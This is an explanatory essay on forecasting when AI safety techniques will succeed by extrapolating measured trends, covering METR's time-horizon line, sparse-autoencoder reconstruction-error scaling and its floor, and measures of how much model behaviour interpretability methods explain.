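# Forecasting when AI safety techniques will succeed by extrapolating their measured progress

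## How a measured trend is turned into a date

Researchers use numbers to score many AI safety techniques, which are methods for understanding, supervising or restraining AI systems. Once enough scores exist, a forecaster can plot them over time, draw a curve through them and read off the date when the curve reaches a level that would count as success. People have long used Moore's law to forecast the density of computer chips in this way. Unlike a survey of experts or a project plan, the method starts from past measurements and a rule for extending them.

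The forecast starts with a safety metric, a number that scores how well a technique works on a stated test. Repeated measurements of the metric form a series, and the forecaster fits a curve to it. The curve can be a straight line, an exponential, or one that levels off. The threshold is the metric value that counts as success in the forecast, and the crossing date is when the fitted curve reaches it.

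Researchers have tracked four families of safety metric for long enough to try extrapolating them. The first is reconstruction error. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite a model's internal activations (the numbers passing between its layers) as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary, and reconstruction error is the part of those activations it fails to reproduce. The second is the explained share, the fraction of a model's behaviour or internal activity that a method for working out what happens inside the model (an interpretability method) accounts for by some stated measure. The third, performance gap recovered (PGR), applies when a weak teacher supervises a strong student. It is the share of the performance gap between the teacher and a fully supervised version of the student that the student closes with only the teacher's supervision. The fourth is attack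 success rate, the share of attempts to obtain forbidden output from a model ("jailbreaks") that succeed on a given test.

### The straight-line case

Let $m_0$ be the height of the line at date $t_0$, usually the date of the latest measurement. Let $b$ be the change in the metric per year and $\theta$ the threshold. The line is $m(t) = m_0 + b(t - t_0)$. Setting $m(t)$ equal to $\theta$ and solving for $t$ gives the crossing date:

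$$t^* = t_0 + \frac{\theta - m_0}{b}$$

The formula also works for metrics that should fall, such as reconstruction error. For these, $\theta$ is below $m_0$ and $b$ is negative, so the signs cancel. If the metric is moving away from the threshold, the formula gives a date in the past, which means the line will not reach the threshold in the future.

A hypothetical score that stands at 70 and rises 5 points a year will reach a target of 95 in 5 years, which is the remaining 25 points divided by the slope. If the slope could be off by 1.5 points a year either way, the wait could be as long as 7.1 years (at 3.5 points a year) or as short as 3.8 (at 6.5). Because the gap is divided by the slope, equal errors in the slope shift the date unequally, by 2.1 years later or 1.2 years earlier. The wait grows without limit as the slope approaches zero, so if a slope of zero also fits the data, the forecast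 has no latest date.

A wrong threshold does tamer damage. Its error passes into the date divided by $b$, so at 5 points a year a threshold 5 points higher costs one extra year, whether the crossing is 5 years off or 50. The two errors can also compound:

| Years until crossing, from a score of 70 | Slope 3.5 | Slope 5 | Slope 6.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 90 | 5.7 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| Threshold 95 | 7.1 | 5.0 | 3.8 |
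| Threshold 98 | 8.0 | 5.6 | 4.3 |

For small errors there is a general rule. Write $D = (\theta - m_0)/b$ for the wait. Then

$$\delta t^* \approx \frac{\delta\theta - \delta m_0}{b} - D\,\frac{\delta b}{b}$$

If the true slope is 10% below the estimate, the wait is about 10% longer than forecast, so the error in the date grows in proportion to how far ahead the forecast reaches. The errors in $b$ and $m_0$ usually aren't independent, because a line that is too steep also tends to be too high at its latest point. Both errors make the forecast date too early.

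An error of 1.5 points a year is plausible when there are only a few readings. Suppose the invented score has five yearly readings that scatter by about 3 points around the line. Ordinary regression then gives the slope a standard error of about 0.95 points a year and, because there are so few readings, a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 8. Even with the starting level held fixed, the crossing could be anywhere from 3 to nearly 13 years away. If the two oldest readings are dropped and the scatter stays the same, the interval for the slope includes zero.

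### METR's time horizon

The best-known forecast of this kind concerns what AI systems can do, not how safe they are. It comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, ranging from about a second of human work to 30 hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks, estimated the rest, and ran each AI model about eight times per task. For each model they then fitted

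$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

where $t$ is the human time for the task, $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls off with length. The fitted $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon: the length of task, in human time, at which it succeeds half the time. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds. OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes.

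The date comes from a second fit, a straight line through the logarithm of $h$ plotted against each model's release date. The horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues set the threshold at 167 hours, a month of full-time work. The line reaches that threshold around mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide.

This is the straight-line formula with the logarithm of the horizon as the metric, so errors affect the date in the same way. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the starting point is o1, an earlier OpenAI model with a horizon of 39 minutes. A one-month horizon is about eight doublings away, which takes 4.8 years at 218 days per doubling. The wait would grow by another 4.8 years if the doubling time were twice as long, but by only 0.6 years, the length of one doubling, if o1's true horizon were half as long as measured.

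This helps METR, because the level is the less certain part. In a March note on modelling choices, METR (2026) estimated that the selection of tasks often creates uncertainty of a factor of two in both directions. Removing the publicly available tasks cut the measured horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to about 7. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) published the view of one of the paper's main authors that the slope and the extrapolated date matter more than any single model's value.

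Moving the threshold shifts the date by one doubling time for each doubling between the old threshold and the new one. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends the same kind of line to a workday (8 hours), a workweek (40), a workmonth (167) and a workyear (2,000). Going from a workmonth to a workyear takes 3.6 doublings, or about two years at the pace that Kwa and colleagues measured. *The Customer Is the Builder* resamples the models 10,000 times to put bands around its dates, but the bands are too narrow because they leave out the uncertainty in METR's sample of tasks.

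### When the horizontal axis is not time

METR plots its metric against calendar time. A study of a safety technique may instead plot the metric against a resource, such as the width of an autoencoder's dictionary or the compute spent on training. A team can train every version within the same few months, so even a clean curve may not show how the metric changes over time.

To get a date out of such a curve, a forecaster has to assume how fast people will increase the resource for this technique. If the metric gains $s$ points per doubling of the resource, and the resource doubles $g$ times a year, the slope in calendar time is $b = sg$. Suppose the invented score gains 4 points per doubling of compute, so that it needs 6.25 doublings to cover its 25 points. Kwa and colleagues cite estimates that the compute used to train frontier models doubles every 6 to 10 months, and at that pace the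 score would reach the threshold in 3.1 to 5.2 years. But those estimates describe the budget for the AI models themselves, and a laboratory may not raise its budget for a safety technique at the same rate. If that budget doubles every two years, the wait is 12.5 years. If it stays flat, the score never reaches the threshold, even if the curve is correct.

Errors in the two rates multiply. If $s$ and $g$ are each 20% lower than the forecaster assumed, $b$ is 36% lower and the wait is 56% longer.

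A forecast based on a trend over calendar time also depends on a schedule for inputs such as training spending, even if the forecaster doesn't state it. Leaving the schedule unstated doesn't make it more likely to hold. METR's trend rose while developers kept spending more on training, and Kwa and colleagues expect limits on compute to slow it somewhat, with better algorithms partly offsetting the slowdown.

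### Four assumptions behind any date

Whatever the axis, the date depends on four assumptions: that the curve continues, that the forecaster knows the right threshold, that the metric keeps measuring the same thing, and that the systems measured resemble the systems that matter. METR's trend has had problems with all four, and METR's own staff documented many of these problems.

Past data cannot guarantee that the trend will continue. The two-year interval around mid-2029 does not account for future changes in the trend, and Kwa and colleagues attribute most of their overall uncertainty to such changes and to the differences between their tasks and actual work. Fitting only the models of 2024 and 2025 would have moved the date to around 2027, though that fit rested on seven models. The choice of curve can move the date much further. METR's January note describes a timelines model from AI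 Futures, a forecasting group, in which horizons grow faster than exponentially. Changing the single parameter that sets how much faster they grow moves the predicted arrival of an automated coder between 2028 and 2050, and there is little data for estimating that parameter.

The 167-hour threshold is based on argument rather than measurement. One reason Kwa and colleagues give is that new employees begin to finish their onboarding after about a month, so a system with that horizon might pick up context as an employee does. This is a sensible guess, but according to the January note, some work needs success rates of 98% or more before anyone would hand it over, and a one-month horizon at 50% success doesn't show that a system meets that standard. The problem is worse for safety metrics, because few of them have an agreed value that would be enough.

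Improving a test can change the trend it measures. In January, METR (2026) released a larger suite of 228 tasks and re-estimated 14 models on it. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which shortens a forecast of eight doublings from 3.6 years to 2.9. METR thinks this is probably because the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Equal distances on the scale can also represent unequal increases in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on the chart.

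The tasks measured may not resemble the work being forecast. METR's January note reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on computer tasks that require vision than on software tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal use of AI to argue that real work is much messier than the benchmark, and that the gap is widening. This weakens the case for treating the crossing date as a date for real projects, though I would not count it as a refutation of the trend on METR's tasks, which is a different measurement. Safety metrics tend to have a mismatch in time as well, because researchers measure a technique on existing models while the forecast is about models that nobody has built.

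### What safety metrics usually lack

For all this, METR's series is about as good as material for extrapolation gets, and three of its features rarely carry over to safety.

The time horizon has no upper limit, because a task can always be longer, so its straight line on the logarithmic chart never has to bend. By contrast, the explained share and the attack success rate are percentages, full recovery of the performance gap is 100%, and reconstruction error cannot fall below zero. If the invented score is out of 100, it reaches its maximum after six years, yet the line would put it at 105 a year later. A curve has to flatten as it nears a limit, and the early points give little indication of where. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its running record of results, gives this as a reason not to fit a levelling-off curve to the horizons, since small differences in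 early data produce very different ceilings.

Even on a scale with no upper limit, measuring longer values requires longer tasks. In its record, METR labels values above 16 hours unreliable on the 228-task suite. The next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), followed in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and models did worse on work that required judgment.

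METR also has data on many models. By January 2026 its original series included 33, of which 17 were the best available when they came out. The horizon doubled almost twelve times from GPT-2 to o3, so whether GPT-2's true value was half a second or three seconds hardly affects the trend. A safety metric may have only a handful of points, each from a different paper, that cover a narrow range. Such data are no better for forecasting than the five yearly readings above, and may be worse.

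METR also tests its models on mostly the same tasks. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains why this was new. Models master an ordinary benchmark soon after it appears, and scores on its harder successor can't be compared with the old ones, so no long trend line can run through both. If METR's tasks are too easy, every horizon comes out too long, but the slope changes little. In a series that combines different laboratories' tests, one easier test can change the slope. Suppose the invented score's five readings would have been 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70, but the last comes from an easier test and reads 75. The fitted slope rises from 5 to 6, the line's latest value rises from 70 to 73, and the crossing moves from 5 years away to 3.7.

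## Reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders

Researchers usually plot reconstruction error against the width of an autoencoder's dictionary rather than against time, and the curve is unusually regular. In 2024, OpenAI researchers fitted a formula to it that includes a floor, a level of error that remains however wide the dictionary gets. If a forecaster leaves out the floor, the predicted date for reaching a target error will be too early, or the target will be below the floor and never be reached.

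### How an autoencoder rebuilds an activation

For every token (a word or piece of a word) that a language model processes, each layer passes on a list of $d$ numbers called the activation, $x$. The autoencoder's dictionary contains $n$ items, each also a list of $d$ numbers, in effect a direction in the same space. The dictionary's width, $n$, is usually far larger than $d$.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained autoencoders that work in three steps:

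1. Subtract a fixed offset $b$ from the activation and multiply the result by a matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$. This gives one score for each of the $n$ items.
2. Keep the $k$ largest scores and set all the others to zero. The number $k$ is the number of active items, often somewhere between 16 and a few hundred.
3. Multiply each surviving score by its item, add up the results, and add the offset back.

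In symbols, with the items as the columns of a second matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$:

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

Training adjusts both matrices and the offset to minimise the squared distance between $x$ and the rebuilt $\hat{x}$. Researchers hope that a person can then recognise what individual items stand for. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, Gao and colleagues found an item for profanity, and forcing its score below zero made the model swear much less. Other designs keep every score that exceeds a threshold, so $k$ is the average number kept.

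Normalised error divides the squared distance by what a trivial method would get. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, write it as

$$L = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. A value of 0 is a perfect copy, and 1 is no better than always guessing the mean. Another name for the same quantity is the fraction of variance unexplained.

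Suppose an activation is $(3, 1)$, there is no offset, and $k = 1$. The dictionary has two items, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and each item's score is its overlap with the activation. The scores are 3 and 1, so the autoencoder keeps the first item and rebuilds the activation as $(3, 0)$. The squared error is 1 and the activation's squared length is 10, so the normalised error is 0.10 if activations average zero and this one is typical. If the dictionary also had a third item, $(0.96, 0.28)$, which points almost the same way as the activation, that item's score would be 3.16. The rebuilt activation would be about $(3.03, 0.88)$, and the normalised error would drop to about 0.001. The autoencoder would still use only one item, so the improvement would come entirely from having more items to choose from.

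### The scaling law

Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries of increasing width on the activations of GPT-2 small and of a family of models built like GPT-4, up to GPT-4 itself. In its simplest form, with $k$ fixed, the law that describes such results is

$$L(n) = A\,n^{-\alpha}$$

which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Each doubling of the width multiplies the error by $2^{-\alpha}$. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted this form to autoencoders trained on numerical summaries of about 420,000 scientific abstracts. They found exponents between 0.12 and 0.18, with higher values for larger $k$. These are slow rates. Halving the error takes about 47 times the width at 0.18 and about 320 times at 0.12.

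Their line fits well without a floor, but their widest dictionary was only 4.5 times as wide as their narrowest, and a curve that flattens slowly can look straight over so short a stretch. Gao and colleagues covered a wider range and found that a constant term made their fits substantially better. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, write the resulting law as

$$L(n,k) = A(k)\,n^{-\alpha(k)} + B(k)$$

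The first term is the part of the error that wider dictionaries remove. $B(k)$ is the floor. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues published constants that give

$$A(k) = e^{-0.50}\,k^{0.26}, \qquad \alpha(k) = 0.017 + 0.042\ln k, \qquad B(k) = e^{-1.32}\,k^{-0.085}$$

Putting two values of $k$ into these formulas shows how much of the error is floor:

| Active items $k$ | Exponent $\alpha$ | Floor $B$ | Error at a width of 1 million | Floor's share of that error |
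|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 56% |
| 128 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 64% |

With a million items in the dictionary, more than half of the remaining error is a floor that widening the dictionary can't reduce. Activating more items lowers this floor slightly, but with these constants, halving it would take about 3,500 times as many active items. The law stops holding long before that, because reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches $d$.

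Gao and colleagues had not expected a floor. They tentatively suggest that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, perhaps including some pure noise. According to Zaher and colleagues, Gao's team also trained autoencoders on random noise and got an exponent of 0.04, against about 0.26 for GPT-2 small. With an exponent of 0.04, the error still falls, but halving it would take more than 30 million times the width. A forecaster could not distinguish this from a floor over any range of widths that a laboratory could practically train.

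The error floor also depends on the autoencoder's design. In Gao's tests, keeping the top $k$ scores gave lower error than the older method, which penalises large scores, and the advantage grew with width. A future design might lower the floor again, but a curve fitted to present autoencoders cannot be used to predict when.

### The GPT-4 autoencoder

Gao and colleagues trained their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million items, on GPT-4's activations for 40 billion tokens, taken from a layer five sixths of the way through the network. Very wide dictionaries tend to have many items that never activate. Up to 90% of items never activated in some of the team's smaller trials, compared with 7% in the 16-million-item dictionary, which was trained with two precautions against this.

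The team tested how much of GPT-4's computation the autoencoder had captured by replacing the real activation with the reconstructed one and running the rest of the model on it. GPT-4's loss, the standard measure of how badly a language model predicts text, rose to the level of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

The same experiment looks much better when the baseline is a model whose activation at that layer is set to zero, because the autoencoder then recovers 98.2% of the loss. Gao and colleagues prefer the comparison with compute, since zeroing the activation damages the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well against it. A forecaster who set the threshold at 95% of the loss recovered would have declared success, even though using the autoencoder's reconstruction still worsened the model as much as a 90% cut in training compute would.

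Reconstruction error tracks this loss, but imperfectly. Gao and colleagues found a clean power law between the two when they fixed $k$ and changed only the width. Peter and Søgaard compared several kinds of autoencoder on Google's Gemma 2 2B model and found a correlation of about 0.8. The relationship is imperfect partly because reconstruction error counts every direction in the activation equally, while the model may depend on some directions much more than on others.

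The team left the 16-million-item autoencoder out of the fitted width curve because they lacked the compute to train it until its error stopped falling. It would have been the best available check on the extrapolation because it is the widest.

The compute needed to train a sparse autoencoder grows faster than its dictionary width, $n$. For autoencoders trained on GPT-4's activations, the number of training tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$. The autoencoder must also score every item for every token, so compute per token grows about in proportion to $n$, and total compute grows roughly as $n^{1.65}$. By that estimate, a dictionary ten times as wide takes about 45 times as much compute to train. The estimate is optimistic for very wide dictionaries, since Gao and colleagues expect the token requirement to grow faster at some point; otherwise each item would eventually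 get almost no training signal.

Meanwhile, the model under study may change. With $k$ held constant, larger models in the GPT-4 family needed wider dictionaries to reach the same error, and the scaling exponent was also worse. Gao and colleagues describe this only qualitatively. A crossing date extrapolated from GPT-4's curve therefore applies to GPT-4, and a larger successor would cross later or, if its error floor is higher, perhaps not at all.

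### Is the floor real?

A constant term that improves a fit is weak evidence on its own, because almost any extra parameter will improve a fit somewhat. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) examined the error directly in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They ran public autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 on about 247,000 activations, then fitted a linear map from each activation to the autoencoder's error on it. On held-out activations, the map predicted about half of the error, ranging from 15% to 72% across autoencoders.

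The predictable, or linear, part of the error shrank as dictionaries widened, as expected if it consists of items the autoencoder hasn't learned yet. The remainder, which Engels and colleagues call nonlinear error, stayed about the same at the middle layers of both Gemma models when they held $k$ fixed. They then trained a new autoencoder on each part. The one trained on nonlinear error left 59% of it unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its items were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. These gaps are modest. The two parts differed more clearly when a better procedure for choosing the active items cut total error by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

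The nonlinear part of the error also contains information the model uses. When Engels and colleagues added each part of the error back into the reconstruction, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to that part's size. So if the nonlinear error persists, the dictionary will still miss some of what the model uses.

It is unclear how general the result is. At four other layers, the nonlinear error fell somewhat as width increased, though there were few autoencoders to test there. Engels and colleagues also extended their flat line to much wider dictionaries by assuming that the pattern continues, so anyone who uses their chart to set a floor on the error is relying on that assumption.

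Zaher and colleagues asked whether the floor appears at other layers. The original law came from a single layer of GPT-4, so they fitted it to 844 public autoencoders covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Only six layers had autoencoders of three or more widths, and most had just two. Two points always fit a straight line on logarithmic axes, whether or not there is a floor, so they could not estimate the floor at layers with only two widths.

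At those six layers, the law with a floor was compared with three other curve shapes. It fit best at five layers and was competitive at the sixth. At the three of these layers that are in the smaller model, the exponent was between 0.38 and 0.40 when the fit included a floor, but ranged from 0.12 to 0.23 when it didn't. A forecaster who left out the floor would conclude that autoencoders improve about half as fast at one layer as at another, when the layers differ mainly in how high their floors are.

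Their explanation is that if activations lie on a curved surface, a handful of active dictionary items can span only a flat piece of space, and the surface bends away from it. In an experiment on 150 artificial surfaces, curvature was the main predictor of the error left at the widest dictionary, and exactly flat surfaces were reconstructed almost perfectly. The surface's number of dimensions mostly determined the rate of improvement. At the six Gemma layers, higher fitted floors were associated with more curvature and more dimensions, but six layers in two related models are weak evidence.

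The flattening in the Gemma data could also come from undertraining, because the widest public autoencoders had received less training relative to their size. Undertraining raises a dictionary's error, so if only the widest ones are undertrained, the curve flattens just as it would near a floor. Zaher and colleagues screened out points that didn't fit the law's general shape, most of them at the two largest widths, and they describe their results as applying to this collection of autoencoders. In the conference abstract of *The Geometric Wall*, they wrote that any sparse linear approximation of a curved surface must leave an irreducible residual, but in the full paper they leave open whether the floor in real models would survive in an infinitely wide dictionary.

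*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) raises a different worry, that an autoencoder may keep lowering its error instead of learning rarer concepts. The paper starts from the idea that some of the concepts a model represents are continuous. An ordinary concept is a single direction in activation space, but a continuous one might be a shape such as a circle, which the paper calls a feature manifold. The autoencoder can keep lowering its error by covering the circle with more and more items, each responsible for a shorter arc.

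Whether it pays to do so depends on two rates. Suppose the $i$-th most common concept occurs with frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+a)}$, and the error on a continuous concept falls as $m^{-\beta}$ when $m$ items cover it. If $\beta$ is smaller than $a$, the total error falls as $n^{-\beta}$ while the number of concepts discovered grows only as

$$D(n) \propto n^{(1+\beta)/(1+a)}$$

With $a = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, a dictionary ten times as wide finds about 6.3 times as many concepts. In a simulation with one continuous concept and many ordinary ones, a dictionary of 100 million items found only 3 million concepts. The error would still fall as a smooth power law, so the problem would not be visible in the error curve.

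Michaud and colleagues don't claim that real autoencoders behave like this, and nobody knows either rate for a real language model. They also trained autoencoders on artificial shapes whose points varied in their distance from the centre. There the error levelled off early, so adding more items would have done little to reduce it. If real concepts have that form, the problem may be small.

### What an unnoticed floor does to a forecast

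Suppose an autoencoder's error is 0.30 at some width $n_0$, of which 0.10 is floor, and the other 0.20 shrinks with an exponent of 0.2. The true curve is

$$L(n) = 0.10 + 0.20\left(\frac{n}{n_0}\right)^{-0.2}$$

A forecaster who doesn't know about the floor measures the error at $n_0$ and at $10n_0$. The second reading is 0.226. A straight line through the two on logarithmic axes has an exponent of about 0.123, and the forecaster extends it:

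| Width, as a multiple of $n_0$ | Error on the line without a floor | True error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 10 | 0.226 | 0.226 |
| 100 | 0.171 | 0.180 |
| 285 | 0.150 | 0.165 |
| 1,024 | 0.128 | 0.150 |
| 7,800 | 0.100 | 0.133 |

The line reaches an error of 0.15 at about 285 times the starting width, but the true curve reaches it at about 1,000 times. If dictionaries doubled in width every year, the forecast would be 8.2 years and the actual wait 10 years. The gap is larger in compute, since by the $n^{1.65}$ estimate the wider dictionary takes about eight times as much compute to train as the one in the forecast.

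The forecast error grows rapidly as the threshold is lowered. The forecast line reaches 0.12 at about 1,800 times the starting width, while the true curve reaches it at 100,000 times. The forecast line reaches 0.10 at about 7,800 times the starting width, or just under 13 years at one doubling a year, but the true curve never does.

For any threshold beyond the second reading, the forecast date is too early, even though the forecaster's exponent of 0.123 is well below the true 0.2. On logarithmic axes the true curve keeps flattening, so it always lies above the forecaster's straight line after the second reading.

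A third reading at 100 times $n_0$ would help only if it were accurate, because the line and the true curve differ there by 0.009, about 5% of the error. A difference in training or in the choice of text could easily hide that gap, and could also suggest a floor that doesn't exist, which would make the forecast date too late.

Different teams may report reconstruction error on different scales. Gao and colleagues divide the error by the error of always guessing the mean activation. Zaher and colleagues divide each activation's error by the activation's squared length, then discard the top and bottom 5% of the results before averaging. Their results therefore shouldn't be plotted on the same chart.

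### Why zero error would not mean understanding

Gao and colleagues point out that an autoencoder could remove this floor and reach zero error without explaining anything. With an infinitely wide dictionary and $k = 1$, it could place an item at every point in the activation space and rebuild each activation perfectly with a single item. In the invented example above, this would mean adding $(3, 1)$ itself to the dictionary, along with every other activation. The dictionary would then be a lookup table in which each entry described one state of the model and was unrelated to its neighbours, so a person reading the entries would learn no more than from the raw activations.

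Nobody will build that dictionary, but ordinary widening can also lower error without making the items more meaningful, because a wider dictionary has more items to choose from. Gao and colleagues therefore consider it unfair to compare error across widths, although the scaling law consists of such comparisons. They added other tests: whether an autoencoder has an item for known concepts such as sentiment, whether a simple pattern of words predicts when an item activates, and whether removing an item affects only a few of the model's predictions. Scores on these tests generally improved with width, which is evidence in favour of larger dictionaries. Allowing more items to be active at once lowered the error but made items harder to explain by word patterns.

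In other measurements, lower error went with less interpretable items. O'Neill and colleagues had one language model label each item and another use the label to predict when the item would activate. The predictions were better for smaller dictionaries with fewer active items, probably because broad topics are easier to label than narrow ones. Peter and Søgaard compared two ways of getting dictionaries of several sizes from one autoencoder. Training the sizes together, nested inside each other, gave lower error, but trimming an ordinary autoencoder gave more interpretable items. A forecaster who tracked only reconstruction error would have counted a switch to the nested design as progress.

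## The share of a model's behaviour that has been explained

A dictionary can rebuild a model's activations without anyone understanding them, so some researchers try to measure directly the share of behaviour that has been explained. They have no standard method. Published figures use very different denominators, and some measures give high scores even when there is almost nothing to explain.

### Explanations of single neurons

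*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) studied the neurons of GPT-2 XL. A neuron is one of the model's basic computing units and produces one number, its activation, per token. GPT-4 looked at text on which a neuron was active and wrote a short description of what seemed to trigger it. It then used the description to guess the neuron's activations on text. The description's score is the correlation between the guessed and true activations.

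OpenAI found explanations scoring at least 0.8 for over 1,000 of the model's 307,200 neurons, or about 0.3%. The vast majority of explanations scored poorly. Each score is the correlation between a neuron's actual activations and those guessed from its explanation, so a score of 0.8 means that the guesses, suitably rescaled, account for 64% of the variance in that neuron's activations. Neither the 0.3% nor the 64% is a share of the model's behaviour, because the explanations describe when a neuron activates but not how it affects the output.

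*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) audited the same explanations, looking at the top 0.6% of neurons by GPT-4's own scores. When the description implied that a neuron should activate, it did so only 64% of the time. The audit also tested whether intervening on neurons changed how the model handled the concept in the description, and found little to no causal effect even for the most confident explanations.

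The score is also higher when a more capable model writes the explanations and lower when the model being explained is larger.

### Loss recovered

Causal scrubbing, a method from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, tests an explanation of a whole behaviour. The researcher states which parts of the model matter and what information each part carries. A program then replaces activations with ones from other inputs, chosen so that the swap should make no difference if the explanation is right. If the model's predictions get much worse, the explanation has left something out. The usual score is the share of the loss recovered:

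$$R = \frac{L_{\text{base}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{base}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{model}}$ is the loss of the intact model, $L_{\text{scrubbed}}$ is the loss after the swaps, and $L_{\text{base}}$ is the loss of an uninformative baseline, such as the model's own predictions shuffled between inputs.

Suppose the model's loss is 3.0 and the swaps raise it to 3.5. The same explanation then recovers 75% against a baseline with a loss of 5 and 94% against a baseline with a loss of 12. The 98.2% for Gao and colleagues' GPT-4 autoencoder comes from the same formula.

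### Circuits

A circuit is a subset of a model's parts that is supposed to carry out one task. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues looked for the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to identify indirect objects. A typical prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". GPT-2 small gets about 80% of such prompts right, according to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026). The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens.

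Wang and colleagues judged it by three criteria. Let $F$ be a measure of performance on the task, such as how far the model favours "Mary" over "John". As *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* sets out, a circuit $C$ is faithful to the full model $M$ if

$$|F(C) - F(M)|$$

is small. To compute $F(C)$, the researcher has to disable everything outside the circuit. Completeness is stricter. It requires the circuit and the full model to stay close even after the researcher removes the same parts from both. If two heads can each do the same job, a circuit with only one of them may be faithful, but removing that head would ruin the circuit and leave the model almost unharmed. Minimality requires every part of the circuit to be needed. Wang and colleagues concluded that the three tests supported their circuit but also revealed gaps in it.

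Each of these scores is a fraction of one model's performance on one kind of sentence. The scores also depend on how the researcher disables the rest of the model, a step called ablation. Suppose the heads outside the circuit always add the same constant, and later heads depend on it. If the researcher sets the outside heads' outputs to zero, the constant disappears and the circuit may fail, but the same circuit passes if the researcher replaces those outputs with their averages, which keeps the constant.

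*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices of this sort:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate components, the connections between them or whole paths
- what to put in place of the removed activations
- whether to do so at every token
- whether to start from the intact model or from an ablated one
- whether to ablate the circuit or everything else

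The options the paper gives as examples allow 384 combinations, though some may make little sense. No two of the earlier studies it compares made all the same choices. Differences between their faithfulness scores may therefore come from the circuits or from the tests.

The measured share also depends on the wording of the prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that identify indirect objects, using several variants of the prompt, then tested each circuit on other variants. When circuits were limited to 5% of the model's connections, the published faithfulness scores ranged from −0.85 to 0.42. On the usual scale, 1 matches the full model and 0 is no better than ablating everything. A circuit found on prompts with two people scored 0.07 on those prompts and −0.62 on prompts with three. Larger circuits would probably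 score higher, but these results make it hard to give a single explained share even for one small model and one task.

### Attribution graphs

The most ambitious coverage figures come from Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025), which describes a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. The transcoder predicts the outputs of a model's neuron layers from a small number of active dictionary items, or features, and can replace those layers. When a transcoder with 10 million features replaced the neuron layers of an 18-layer research model, the resulting model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so very easy tokens did not inflate the result.

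To study a single prompt, they add back whatever the transcoder got wrong. The corrected version gives exactly the original output, so comparing outputs can no longer measure coverage. Instead, they draw an attribution graph, whose arrows show how strongly features and input tokens influence later features and the output. The corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which influence other nodes but have no explanation of their own. Two scores measure how much of the graph depends on them:

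- The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that comes from features or input tokens, not errors. Nodes with more influence on the output get more weight.
- The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that leads all the way back to the input tokens without ending at an error node.

To calculate them, the team ignores the signs of the arrows and rescales those entering each node to sum to 1. If $A$ is the matrix of rescaled arrows, the influence along paths of every length is

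$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

If every node in a chain receives a share $c$ of its input from the previous node and the rest from errors, the completeness score is $c$, but the replacement score is $c^{\ell}$ for a chain of $\ell$ steps. With $c = 0.8$ and three steps, completeness is 0.80 and replacement is only 0.51.

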